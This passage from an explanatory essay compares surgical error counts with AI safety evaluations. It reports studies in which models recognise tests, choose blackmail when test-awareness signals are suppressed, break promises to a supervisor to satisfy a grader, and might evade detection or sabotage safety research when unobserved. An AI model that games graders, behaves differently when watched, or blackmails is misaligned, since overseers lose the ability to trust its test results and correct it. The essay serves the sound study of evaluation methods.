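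Other experiments found larger effects. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes one in which researchers suppressed a model's internal signals associated with recognising a test. The rate at which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. The model had never chosen blackmail before, but with the signals suppressed it did so in 13 of 180 runs (7%), enough to change a safety verdict. Suppressing these signals may disturb more than recognition, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail someone in real use.

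Recognising a test can also make a model behave less safely. In one example from *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model refused a harmful task but complied after researchers pushed its internal activity towards test awareness, possibly because it treated the task as a harmless exercise. According to OpenAI, a model may also recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. An error count from a test the agent recognises can therefore make the agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

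Nayan and colleagues changed only the framing of 200 harmful requests and averaged the results over 35 open models:

| Framing | Share of requests the models complied with |
|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% |
| Says that a grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| Says that the situation is real | 12.2% |

Mentioning a grader made the models more cautious, but saying that the situation was real had a slightly larger effect in the same direction. Both statements may make a request seem more serious, so the fall to 13.2% does not show that these models behave well only in tests.

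A test can be informative even if the agent suspects it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separate suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task. If a request would seem just as suspicious in real use, the agent's response in the test is still representative. They built a simulated coding environment that four models could not reliably tell from real use on ordinary tasks. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could still tell it was a test. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but acknowledge that a model might attempt it only when confident that it would not be caught.

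Some testers no longer rely on results from tests that a model appears to recognise. Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios, one involving blackmail, because Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clear signs of recognising all three as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says that far fewer signs of bad tendencies in future models could make it more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection. A lower count alone therefore cannot show that a model is safer, and METR says that checking requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Surgical examiners seldom have this problem, because recognising an exam does not help a trainee hide a poorly tied knot.

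### Højmark's test of what the model follows

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in reinforcement learning, training in which a grader scores the model's outputs and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

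The team made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents such as memos and articles. In one copy's documents, a grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and was given a coding job that was hard to finish without it. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

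| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With about 300 runs per condition, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 9 to 23 points at the early stage and 73 to 83 at the late stage. The intervals cover only chance variation between runs, and a different set of documents might have produced a different gap.

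The two late copies came from the same model but had learned different things about the grader. A tester who saw only the 9% would think the model mostly kept its promises, and one who saw only the 87% would think it mostly broke them, although each count was accurate for its own condition. This matters for ordinary safety tests because a model that follows its grader has an incentive to behave well whenever it predicts that the grader rewards safety.

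Højmark and colleagues found a similar gap in a second task, on falsifying reports. They also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The late version followed the grader's preference more than the early one did when that preference conflicted with those of users or company leaders, or with European law. Training changed little when the conflict did not involve the grader. This pattern makes it less likely that the late version simply absorbed the documents better. But the increase was clear on only two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the others, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The results do not show how the released o3 behaves.

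### Surgeons who know they are observed

People also change their behaviour when they know someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect). The surgical studies were open to this effect because the rater in the Manitoba thesis stood in the operating room and the Michigan surgeons chose which of their videos to submit. None of the studies compared the same surgeons' errors with and without an observer, so they do not show how large the effect was.

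The closest measurement is from a study by Kengen and colleagues, in which students' damage counts changed with the feedback they got. However, these students were beginners working on a machine rather than surgeons operating on patients.

Measurements made under observation can still predict outcomes. If being watched cut every surgeon's errors by 30%, the counts would be too low, but the surgeons would rank in the same order. The Michigan ratings fit this pattern, since they predicted complications even though the surgeons had chosen the videos.

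A surgeon who tries harder when observed is still limited by skill, but an agent that already knows how to follow a rule can go from frequent violations to none by choosing differently. Another agent in the same test may not change at all. Observation can therefore change how agents rank as well as how many violations each commits, so a count from an observed test is less trustworthy for agents than for surgeons.

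### Few developers and many copies

Surgeons train separately, and a study can recruit dozens of them. Models come from a small number of developers, and models from the same developer tend to resemble each other. Wang and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, three each from Meta, Qwen and Mistral, two each from DeepSeek and Amazon, and one each from Anthropic, Google and Cohere. If scores within a developer correlate at ρ and scores from different developers are unrelated, n models contain about as much information about the average score as

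n² / (n + ρ × Σm(m − 1))

independent ones, where m is the number of models from each developer. For these 22 models, Σm(m − 1) = 52. With an assumed ρ of 0.5, the result is 484 / 48, or about ten. Studies that compare models therefore have less evidence than their sample sizes suggest.

Copying makes a model easier to evaluate, because a test of one copy applies to every other copy that runs with the same software and instructions, while one surgeon's exam result is little evidence of her colleague's competence. But all the copies share any fault the test missed, so an undetected fault matters more in a model than in a surgeon, even when the test is equally accurate. Suppose 100 hospitals each hire a different surgeon, and each surgeon has a 2% chance of a dangerous habit that the exam did not detect. On average two hospitals are affected, and the chance that all of them are is negligible.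 If 100 companies use the same model, and it has a 2% chance of a hidden fault, the average is again two, but there is a 2% chance that all 100 are affected.

Developers also replace models faster than anyone can follow them up. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), for what was then its flagship family, on 26 June, and the card for GPT-6 Astra about ten weeks later. The Southern California team waited two years for some of its results on bladder control. A two-year study of one AI model would mostly describe a product that its developer had already replaced. Researchers instead have to validate a benchmark on a series of models and assume that the relationship between score and behaviour holds for the next one. That assumption may not hold, because the persistence of OpenAI's long-running model led to failures that earlier models had not shown.

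### Running the same case many times

The clearest reason to trust error counts more for agents than for surgeons is that an agent can attempt the same task thousands of times from the same starting point, while a surgeon can remove a particular patient's gallbladder only once. If an agent breaks a rule in 20 of 1,000 independent runs of one case, the 95% confidence interval for its violation rate on that case is about 1.1% to 2.9%.

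Repeated runs can also distinguish two kinds of agent. One has a 10% chance of breaking a rule in every case, while the other always breaks it in 10% of cases and never in the rest. If each agent does 100 cases once, both are likely to have about ten violations. If each does every case ten times, the first agent's violations will be scattered across many cases, while the second agent will break the rule all ten times in about ten cases. The second agent's failures are easier to investigate because a tester can study those cases and look for the trigger.

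The tester can then change one detail and run the case again, as Nayan and colleagues did with the framing of requests. This removes the differences in difficulty that complicate every comparison between surgeons, because the rest of the case stays the same. To check for noise, Nayan and colleagues also compared results for identical harmless requests. The average difference in compliance was 0.14 percentage points and the largest was 0.83, so the testing process added little noise. However, models rarely refuse harmless requests, so this check is weaker evidence of how consistently they respond to harmful ones.

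Running the same cases more times cannot replace testing more cases. Suppose the agent that always breaks the rule in 10% of cases is tested on 40 cases drawn at random. The standard error of its violation rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 40) = 4.7 percentage points, which gives a margin of about 9 points either side. Adding new cases would reduce that margin, but running each of the 40 a thousand times would not, because every run of a case gives the same result.

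Agent researchers have made limited use of this advantage. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark, and Cao and colleagues ran each τ-bench task four times. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of its runs of a task, there is a 66% chance that four runs will show no violation. With 30 runs, that chance falls to 4%.
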